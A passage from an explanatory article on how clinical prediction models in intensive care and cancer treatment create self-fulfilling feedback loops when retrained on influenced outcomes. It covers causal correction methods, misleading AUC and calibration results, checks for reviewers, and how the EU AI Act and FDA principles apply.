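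Accounting for treatment produces a "prediction under intervention", the probability of an outcome for a patient with certain characteristics if doctors give a specified treatment. An ordinary model leaves treatment out, so its predictions depend on whom doctors treated in the past. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Their risk was low because hospitals had given them intensive care, and a hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have denied them that care.

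The two kinds of prediction can differ a lot. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, studied 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old, they estimated a 43% risk of dying within ten years if hospitals went on allocating transplants as before. If nobody received a transplant, the estimate was 59% to 62%, depending on the method.

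### Counting only the treated patients

At the invented hospital, 24 of the 120 treated patients without a prediction survived, as did 16 of the 80 treated patients with one. In total, 40 of the 200 treated patients survived, or 20%, with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

The developer can pool the two groups here because a prediction has no further effect on survival once doctors have decided to continue treatment. The 800 deaths after withdrawal show only that nobody survives without treatment, so they don't improve the 20% estimate. Keeping every case therefore adds only 80 useful outcomes.

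In the first self-fulfilling loop, naive retraining pushed the predicted risk of death from 80% towards 100%. A model that predicts the risk if treated would still give 80% after every round of retraining, as long as doctors kept treating some patients. Doctors might still withdraw treatment because 80% looks hopeless to them, but their decisions would no longer change the next prediction.

### Standardisation and weighting

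A simple count works only if the treated patients are typical. Suppose instead that the hospital has 600 severe cases and 400 milder ones, and doctors treat more of the milder ones.

| | Patients | Treated | Survivors among the treated | Survival if treated | Weight per treated patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 600 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 7.5 |
| Milder | 400 | 120 | 42 | 35% | 3.33 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 25% (simple count) | |

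The simple count gives 25%, which is too high because milder cases make up 60% of the treated patients but only 40% of the unit. Standardisation, also known as G-computation, corrects this in three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts survival from the treatment and the patient's characteristics. Here it gives 10% for treated severe cases and 35% for treated milder ones.
2. Use it to predict survival for every patient in the data as if treatment had continued, including those from whom doctors withdrew it.
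3. Average the predictions: (600 × 10% + 400 × 35%) / 1,000 = 20%.

The average describes the whole unit, so for an individual patient the developer uses the predictions from the second step. If the final model will have fewer inputs than the first, the developer fits it to those predictions. According to *Causal Inference and Survey Data in Paediatric Epidemiology*, the statistician James Robins originally proposed G-computation for a harder problem, in which earlier treatment affects the characteristics that guide later treatment.

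The alternative is inverse-probability weighting, this time using the probability that doctors would treat such a patient instead of the probability that the outcome would be recorded. Doctors treated 80 of the 600 severe cases, so each of the 80 has a weight of 600/80, or 7.5. The weighted number of survivors is 8 × 7.5 + 42 × 3.33, or 200 out of 1,000, which is again 20%. Unlike the earlier weighting for unseen outcomes, this method excludes the deaths after withdrawal and counts similar treated patients more heavily in their place.

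The two methods give the same result in this example, but with real data their results usually differ a little. Standardisation depends on a good model of survival, and weighting on a good model of doctors' decisions. If the results are far apart, at least one of those models is probably wrong.

### When the records omit a reason for treatment

Both methods fail if doctors based their decisions on something unrecorded that also affects survival. A cardiovascular risk model from New Zealand, one of van Geloven and colleagues' 2024 examples, includes blood pressure medication among its inputs. For one hypothetical woman, it gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes the medication and 8% if she does not. This difference is no reason to stop taking it, because doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and was not among the model's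 inputs.

In intensive care, the error would more often make treatment look too good, as in the earlier example of hopeful signs at the bedside. Suppose that 400 of the original hospital's 1,000 patients look so weak at the bedside that doctors never continue their treatment, and that these patients would have only a 5% chance of survival with it. The other 600, who include all the treated patients, would have a 20% chance. The database would look the same as before, but average survival if every patient were treated would be 14% instead of 20%. For the 800 patients whose treatment doctors withdrew, it would be 12.5%.

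Without any assumption about how doctors chose whom to treat, the records show only that between 4% and 84% of the 1,000 patients would have survived with treatment. The figure is 4% if treatment would have saved none of the 800 untreated patients, and 84% if it would have saved all of them. Narrowing that range to 20% depends entirely on an assumption about the doctors' reasons. *Precision psychiatry* points out that expert knowledge cannot guarantee such an assumption, since some of the reasons may be unknown.

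One partial check is to compare treated patients who had a prediction with treated patients who did not. Doctors who saw a prediction continued treatment for only one patient in ten. If they chose the most promising patients, those patients should have survived more often than the treated patients without a prediction. At the invented hospital, both groups had a 20% survival rate. This is mildly reassuring, but the difference has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and the check leaves out the 400 weak patients because neither group of doctors treated any of them.

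Doctors reconsider treatment every day, often because the patient has got worse since admission. The 2020 paper by van Geloven and colleagues describes how to handle this with weights that change over time. The developer stops following a patient when the treatment changes and gives more weight to similar patients whose treatment has not changed. If ten similar patients remain on the third day and doctors withdraw treatment from five, each of the other five counts double from then on. The hospital must therefore keep daily records of treatment and of everything that guided it. These records must also show any partial limits on treatment, so that "treated" means the same thing throughout.

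### When doctors always follow the model

Some patients of every kind must also have received the treatment. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) makes it a basic requirement that at least some people in the training data followed the treatment strategy in question.

This condition fails when doctors always obey the model. In the earlier ECMO example, no patient with a predicted survival below 10% received ECMO, so the data contain no outcomes with ECMO for them. Standardisation would have to extrapolate from other patients, and weighting would require dividing by zero. Estimates also become imprecise when doctors treat very few such patients. If doctors had treated only 6 of the 600 severe cases, each of the six would have represented 100 patients, and the estimate for severe cases would have had a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

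Existing ECMO models have a similar gap. The 2024 paper by van Geloven and colleagues cites a review of 58 studies that developed such models, all using data only from patients who had received ECMO. The stated main aim of eleven studies was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Their predictions may be sound for the sort of patient doctors already choose for ECMO, but the hard decisions are about other patients.

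One advantage of strict obedience to a score is that bedside signs that were not recorded cannot have influenced treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) uses this to study models that developers update while they are in use. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a risk of at least 10%, then raises the threshold to 15%. Patients with a 12% risk are treated before the change but not after it, so the hospital can compare the two groups. An update to the model can have the same effect by moving patients across a fixed threshold. The comparison assumes that outcomes depend only on the patients' characteristics, their treatment and chance, so it would be misleading if care improved in other ways between the two periods.

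In the ECMO example, the hospital would have to lower its cut-off before retraining cut the excluded patients' predicted survival from 9% to 0%.

### Recovering the risk without the model

The same data can also give the 12% survival rate under ordinary practice, as Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij show in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*. They treat the launch of a model as a change of "domain", meaning the setting that produces the data. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) explain the kind of diagram this involves in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra square node marks the setting, such as the hospital. Arrows from the square lead to whatever differs between settings.

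In Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij's diagram, the square is a switch that is on when people can see the predictions and off when they can't. The patient's characteristics affect the prediction, the treatment and the outcome. When the switch is on, the prediction also affects the treatment, which affects the outcome. Other information, such as a scan that the model does not use, may affect both treatment and outcome. No arrow runs directly from the switch or the prediction to the outcome, so the model can affect the outcome only through the treatment.

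Boeken and colleagues prove that characteristics and outcomes recorded with the switch on are not enough to recover the risk without the model. Two hospitals could have identical records with the switch on and different death rates with it off. Recovery is possible with what they call a domain pivot, a set of recorded variables that account for the model's whole effect on the outcome. In intensive care these would be the patient's characteristics, the treatment, and any other information that affected both the treatment and the outcome. There are three conditions:

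- Among patients with the same values of these variables, the outcome does not depend on whether the switch is on or which version of the model is running.
- The hospital has recorded the variables both with the switch on and with it off. It needs outcomes only from the first setting.
- Every combination of characteristics, treatment and reasons that occurs with the switch off also occurs with it on.

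The developer then estimates the outcome for each treatment from the influenced cases, and averages the results according to how often doctors choose each treatment on their own. At the invented hospital, doctors without a prediction continue treatment for 60% of patients:

survival without the model = 60% × 20% + 40% × 0% = 12%

The developer could estimate the 20% from the 80 influenced patients alone. Pooling all 200 treated patients gives the 12% a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 points using only the 200 uninfluenced cases. Influenced outcomes can therefore improve even the estimate that discounting is meant to produce.

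A hospital can keep using the model and still find out what doctors would choose without it. Boeken and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their intended treatment before showing them the prediction, then letting them change their minds. Every patient still benefits from the prediction, which removes much of the ethical objection to a hold-out set. However, a doctor may find it easier to state an intention to withdraw life support than to act on it, and months of using the model may already have changed what the doctor intends.

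Their experiment is a small simulation of a self-defeating loop. Without a model, about half of the cases have a bad outcome. A first model triggers preventive action whenever the predicted risk is above 50%, and the action always works, so the share falls to about 3%. Naive retraining would bring it back to about half, as in the earlier cut-off example. Before either model went into use, the method estimated that the launch would change the share by −0.47 and the retraining by +0.47. It also recovered the original relationship between the cases' single characteristic and their risk.

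However, the simulation does not meet the third condition, because every case above the cut-off gets the preventive action once the first model is running, which leaves no untreated high-risk cases to learn from. The regression therefore has to extend a curve fitted to low-risk cases. This is safe with one characteristic and a smooth simulated curve, but much less safe with intensive care patients.

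### Recent work on updating models

Recent papers apply these ideas to models that are already in use or that developers must adapt to new treatments, but mostly outside intensive care. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses records from 4 million people in the UK to study predictions for patients who return for repeated visits. By the second visit, treatment may have changed a patient's blood pressure, which is also an input to the model. For blood pressure drugs, one way of adding treatment effects to the model gave inconsistent risks from visit to visit. A second way fixed this and ranked patients at least as well. But it relies on measurements from an arbitrary first visit, and it assumes that two treatments with the same effect on the inputs have the same effect on the outcome. A ventilator setting and a drug, however, might raise a patient's blood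 oxygen equally but affect survival differently.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates repeated retraining with data on students. Predicted achievement influences which students get extra help, but every student has a minimum chance of getting it and of not getting it. These minimums preserve the overlap that is lost when a model's recommendations are always followed, but in intensive care they would require randomising treatment. The paper also finds that ordinary confidence intervals from a single retraining too rarely contain the value at which repeated retraining would settle.

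*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) examines what a trial of one model can show about its replacement. It assumes that outcomes would be the same where the two models' predictions agree. Where the new model raises alerts that the old one did not, the trial gives only a range of possible effects. The paper narrows this range by assuming that a correct prediction leads to outcomes at least as good as an incorrect one. This second assumption suits diagnosis, where someone can establish the right answer later, but not decisions about withdrawing life support.

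Few hospitals may be ready to account for treatment when they update their models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that many models in clinical use may have no updating strategy.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Excluding influenced outcomes | Accounting for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Outcome under ordinary practice (12% survival) | Outcome if treated (20%), and the 12% if doctors' unaided choices are known |
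| Data needed | A log of who had access to predictions | Treatments, their timing and the reasons for them |
| Main assumption | Patients without a prediction resemble the rest | No unrecorded reason for treatment also affects the outcome |
| Breaks down when | Doctors see a prediction for every patient | Doctors never treat some kinds of patient |
| Warning signs | Few uninfluenced cases in some groups; more withdrawals among patients without predictions | Very large weights; standardisation and weighting disagree |

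Excluding influenced outcomes is better if the hospital has a random hold-out set and wants to know how its patients usually fare, for instance to plan beds. Randomisation then ensures that the main assumption holds, which no record of doctors' reasons can do. Excluding influenced outcomes is also safer if the hospital has good prediction logs but poor records of why doctors stopped treatment.

When the decision is about treatment itself, the developer has to account for treatment and accept the weaker assumption. A hold-out set can help here too. If the invented hospital had chosen its 200 uninfluenced patients at random, withholding the prediction would have raised the share of patients treated by 50 percentage points (from 10% to 60%) and survival by 10 points (from 2% to 12%). Dividing 10 by 50 gives a survival benefit of 20 points for the patients whose treatment depended on whether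 the doctor saw a prediction.

Statisticians call this an instrumental variable estimate, and it needs no record of doctors' reasons. It assumes that predictions affect survival only through treatment, and that a poor prediction never makes a doctor continue treatment they would otherwise have stopped. It is also less precise, with a standard error of nearly 5 points. Neither method has any data on survival with treatment for patients whom doctors would never treat, so the software should not display that figure for them.

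## Judging a retrained model when accuracy can mislead

Reviewers usually decide whether a retrained model is fit to use by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes. They nearly always check discrimination, typically with the AUC, and less often check calibration. Both checks can mislead if doctors acted on the predictions, because the predictions then influenced the outcomes used to judge them.

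Calibration can mislead, as the first self-fulfilling loop showed. A model that predicted certain death became perfectly calibrated once doctors withheld treatment from everyone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines when the AUC misleads in a similar way.

### Better discrimination and more deaths

The main example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients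 it was helping.

To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. An appendix to the preprint by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) shows that with only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better prognosis and the share of deaths that were in the other group.

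- Before the model, everyone gets radiotherapy. 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 60 of the 100 deaths were among patients with fast-growing ones. The AUC is 0.60.
- With the model in use, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 80 of the 120 deaths were among patients with fast-growing ones. The AUC is 0.71.

Twenty more patients have died, and the model looks clearly better than it did before the launch.

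Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse than under the earlier treatment policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after launch. This differs from the usual meaning of the word, since a model that improves outcomes can also meet their definition. Their definition of harm covers only the outcome the model predicts, so it excludes the side effects the centre was trying to avoid.

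They prove that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment raises the chance of the predicted outcome, or leaves it unchanged, in both groups, and that it always falls if the treatment lowers that chance in both. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on historical data, and that accuracy also makes no difference to whether using the model does harm.

### The same change in AUC can mean benefit or harm

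In this setting, the model changes the treatment of only one group. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart, which happens if the patients with the better prognosis do even better or the others do even worse. To tell which of these happened, a reviewer needs to know whom the hospital treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out all the combinations:

| Model directs treatment to | Earlier policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
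|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the top row. The bottom row includes the opposite mistake, in which a hospital abandons a model that works. For example, a hospital might have 100 patients with a 50% risk of a complication and 100 with a 10% risk, and give none of them preventive treatment. It then uses a model to direct treatment to the first group, which cuts that group's risk to 10%. This prevents 40 complications, but the model's AUC drops from 0.74 to 0.50, no better than chance, because both groups now have the same risk. If the hospital's rule is to switch off any model whose AUC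 falls below 0.7, it would switch this one off, and the complications would return.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility should affect how people read studies such as a 2021 evaluation of a widely used commercial sepsis model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them closely and the model seems to perform badly, it may be preventing the events it predicts, and the hospital should perhaps use it more widely.

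The table and the proof together imply that when a treatment helps both groups, the AUC carries no information about harm. The AUC rises if the model directs the treatment to patients with a good prognosis and falls if the model directs it to patients at high risk. In either case, the model does harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, because some patients lose a treatment that worked. It does good if the hospital used to treat no one.

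To see whether it takes unusual conditions for a model to cause harm while its AUC rises, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for nearly 5,000 combinations of settings, leaving out those in which the feature did not predict the outcome. They varied how common the feature was, how strongly it predicted the outcome, how well the treatment worked and how much its effect differed between the groups. The effects were moderate. For example, the strongest treatment effect in the group without the feature would raise the chance of the outcome from 38% to 60%.

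Harm occurred alongside a rising AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme and did not differ greatly between the groups. It still occurred when the calculations included only treatments that were beneficial on average, which is the usual standard for approving a treatment. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The calculations used no patient data, so they show that the problem does not require unusual conditions, but not how often hospitals encounter it.

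### Good calibration before and after the launch

Calibration is more informative, at least the first time a hospital uses a model. The radiotherapy model predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for the others, and both figures are right while everyone gets treatment. After the hospital starts using the model, survival in the second group is 20%. A reviewer who checked each group separately would see that survival in this group is 20 points lower than predicted.

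Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its launch has changed no outcomes. Either doctors treat each group as they did before, or they have changed treatment only for groups where the change makes no difference. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is too strong for decisions about futile treatment. In Lagebrant and colleagues' matched study of cardiac arrest, no patient with two or more unfavourable signs recovered well, even when treatment continued. A model that led doctors to stop treating such patients would remain well calibrated for good recovery. Using it would still matter a great deal to patients and their families, because it would spare some patients weeks of intensive care and shorten the lives of others who would have survived with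 severe disabilities.

Retraining also removes the warning that calibration gives. If the cancer centre retrains on its new records, the model will predict 60% and 20%. Doctors will keep treating only the slow-growing tumours, and both predictions will be exactly right. The second version will have perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the first version before launch. Those figures would make the update look like a success to a reviewer, although 20 in every 200 patients would still die because they no longer get a treatment that the centre used to give.

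### How far the result reaches

The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that it now treats only patients whose prediction is above a cut-off, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The assumption about earlier treatment doesn't hold in intensive care. At the invented hospital, doctors already withdrew treatment from 40% of the 1,000 patients without using a prediction, so a reviewer could not look up the answer in the table.

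The calibration result also depends on having only two kinds of patient. With more features, different kinds of patient can get the same prediction, and changes in their outcomes can cancel out. Suppose two equally large groups both have a predicted risk of 50%, and the doctors' response raises the risk to 60% in one group and lowers it to 40% in the other. The model is still calibrated at 50%, although its use has harmed one group and helped the other.

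Outside experts disagreed somewhat about how urgent the problem is. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, said the UK's National Health Service did not yet use such models very widely. He said AI decision support was more common alongside equipment such as MRI scanners, where it helps with diagnosis. He considered the problem less acute there because the main concerns are missed and false diagnoses, which approval processes already examine.

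Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at the same university, said these were real issues for AI development in the UK. In Harrison's hypothetical example, a hospital gives intensive rehabilitation after knee replacement only to the patients predicted to recover best. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the predictions.

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, recommended human oversight. Oversight is unlikely to be enough by itself, because a human already makes the decision in all these examples. The people overseeing the model also need evidence that is not distorted by the model's influence.

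### Checks for a reviewer

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer their table for working out afterwards whether a hospital did harm by launching a model without a proper evaluation. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models, and they leave how to plan safe monitoring and updates to future work. The following checks use the methods from earlier sections, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

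#### Compare the model with one fitted only to uninfluenced cases

The developer should train a second model on only the uninfluenced cases, using the same inputs, and test both models on uninfluenced cases that neither was trained on. At the invented hospital, the model retrained on all the records predicts 4% survival, and the one trained on uninfluenced cases predicts 12%. On the full set of records, the 4% model has the lower mean squared error, 0.038 against 0.045. On uninfluenced cases, the 12% model has the lower error, 0.106 against 0.112.

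A reversal like this is a bad sign because it means the retrained model is better only at predicting outcomes the earlier version helped to cause. The gap between the two predictions should also be large compared with random error. Here the gap is 8 points, and the random error from 200 uninfluenced cases is 2.3 points. With only ten such cases, the random error would be about 10 points, so finding no gap would offer little reassurance.

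#### Report results by access and by treatment

An overall figure can be right while every part of it is wrong. The model that predicts 4% survival is perfectly calibrated across the invented hospital:

| | Patients | Predicted survival | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction, treatment continued | 120 | 4% | 20% |
| No prediction, treatment withdrawn | 80 | 4% | 0% |
| Prediction shown, treatment continued | 80 | 4% | 20% |
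| Prediction shown, treatment withdrawn | 720 | 4% | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 4% | 4% |

It is a bad sign if treated patients survive far more often than the model predicts. Some difference is normal because doctors tend to continue treatment for the more promising patients. A large difference in treatment between patients with and without a prediction is stronger evidence of a problem. Here doctors withdrew treatment from 40% of patients without a prediction and 90% of patients with one. If the two groups were equally ill, the prediction caused the difference.

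An empty row is also a bad sign. If no patients of a given kind continued treatment, the reviewer cannot tell from the records whether the model is wrong about them. If the developer says the model predicts survival with treatment, the reviewer should compare its predictions with the outcomes of treated patients only, weighted to represent the rest.

#### Vary the discount

The developer should report predictions for several weights on influenced outcomes, including 0 and 1. At the invented hospital, predicted survival is 4% at full weight, 7% at a weight of 0.25 and 12% at 0. If the unit offered a treatment only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, patients would qualify under only the last of these weights. A decision that depends this heavily on the weight is a bad sign, particularly if the developer chose the weight after seeing the results.

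Predictions that hardly change with the weight given to influenced cases are reassuring only if the group contains enough uninfluenced cases. If it contains none, every weight above 0 gives the same predictions. The reviewer should therefore ask for the number of uninfluenced cases in each group as well as the predictions.

#### Follow groups whose predicted risk keeps rising

The developer should run every archived version of the model on the same patients and list the groups whose predicted risk rose at each update. In the first self-fulfilling loop, the predicted risk rose from 80% to 96% and then to 99.2%. Shrinking rises like these are typical of a loop that is settling.

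Patients may be getting sicker, so the reviewer should also look at treatment. If the predicted risk keeps rising while doctors treat fewer patients in the group, and treated patients survive as often as before, the model is probably learning from outcomes that its own predictions influenced. If survival among treated patients is also falling, something else may have changed.

If four successive versions of the model were trained on separate data and nothing real had changed, about one group in 24 would show three rises in a row in predicted risk by chance, causing a false alarm. A self-defeating loop makes predicted risk fall or swing, so a group whose predicted risk drops sharply after an update also deserves attention, especially if doctors might respond by giving it less preventive care.

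#### Measure what happens to patients

None of these checks shows whether patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes. If patients do worse when their caregivers have the model, that is a bad sign, whatever its AUC. If they do no better, the hospital needs some other reason to keep using it, such as sparing patients burdensome treatment.

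Comparing outcomes before and after the launch is easier and may reveal harm if the hospital chooses in advance which groups to watch, but the comparison also reflects anything else that changed in that time.

Trials have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 20% to 22%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 13,000 patients. If it randomised wards of 200 patients, and differences between wards accounted for 2% of the variation in outcomes, it would need about 65,000. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. A trial of the first version is also weak evidence about the fourth. A permanent hold-out set has less statistical power but gives a running comparison for each version.

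### What the rules require

Of the regulators discussed here, only the European Union has a legal provision aimed directly at feedback loops. Article 15 of its AI Act covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must design these systems to prevent or minimize the influence of "possibly biased outputs" on what they later learn from, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

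As of December 2026, this provision is law but does not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed it. The provision will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include some systems for judging creditworthiness and for law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the law firm Cobalt. It will therefore apply to a mortality model that counts as a high-risk medical device from August 2028.

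The Act will apply to models already in use by then only if their design changes significantly after that date, and the amended article does not specify whether retraining is such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The wording of Article 15 is also open to argument. A developer might say that a model retrained once a year does not "continue to learn". Outputs can also start a loop without being biased. In the first self-fulfilling loop, the original model's prediction of an 80% risk of death was exactly right, and the harm came from how doctors responded.

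The Act's rules on records would help a reviewer only a little. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically and that developers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each result, but no equivalent rule requires a record of which doctor saw which prediction.

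Six months is also too short for a model that a developer retrains every year, let alone for one that predicts recovery two years after a brain injury. Some of these duties may also be reduced for medical devices, because the European Commission can limit them where other product law gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the 2021 and 2023 guiding principles of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let developers describe certain planned updates during the initial approval, partly so that each update does not need a new approval. The principles mention monitoring for safety after launch, but this monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance. A European Medicines Agency recommendation for planned monitoring has the same limitation. A change plan that accepted any new version with good calibration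 and an AUC at least as high as the last version's would accept the retrained radiotherapy model.

Published studies may not give a reviewer the missing information either. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting on prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect the model's performance after launch. They want future rules to include real-time audits, surveillance after launch and periodic recalibration. Recalibration could do harm if the rules did not also specify which outcomes to use. In their own ECMO example, recalibration lowers predicted survival from 9% to 0%.

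Prince and colleagues write that limiting the harm from self-fulfilling machine learning would require "proactive regulation in the AI design process", but they do not describe it. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest because it regulates how developers build a system. But neither the AI Act nor the FDA's principles nor TRIPOD+AI requires developers to discount influenced outcomes or hospitals to record who had access to a prediction. HL7's labels for AI-generated data do not make up for this omission.

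Access records are a stronger candidate for a legal requirement than discounting. Discounting is only one of several defensible methods, and the right weight varies between hospitals and groups of patients. Access records make every method of checking for a loop easier, and a hospital that did not log what its doctors saw cannot reliably reconstruct that information years later. Until a rule requires access records, a hospital can make them a condition of buying the model.
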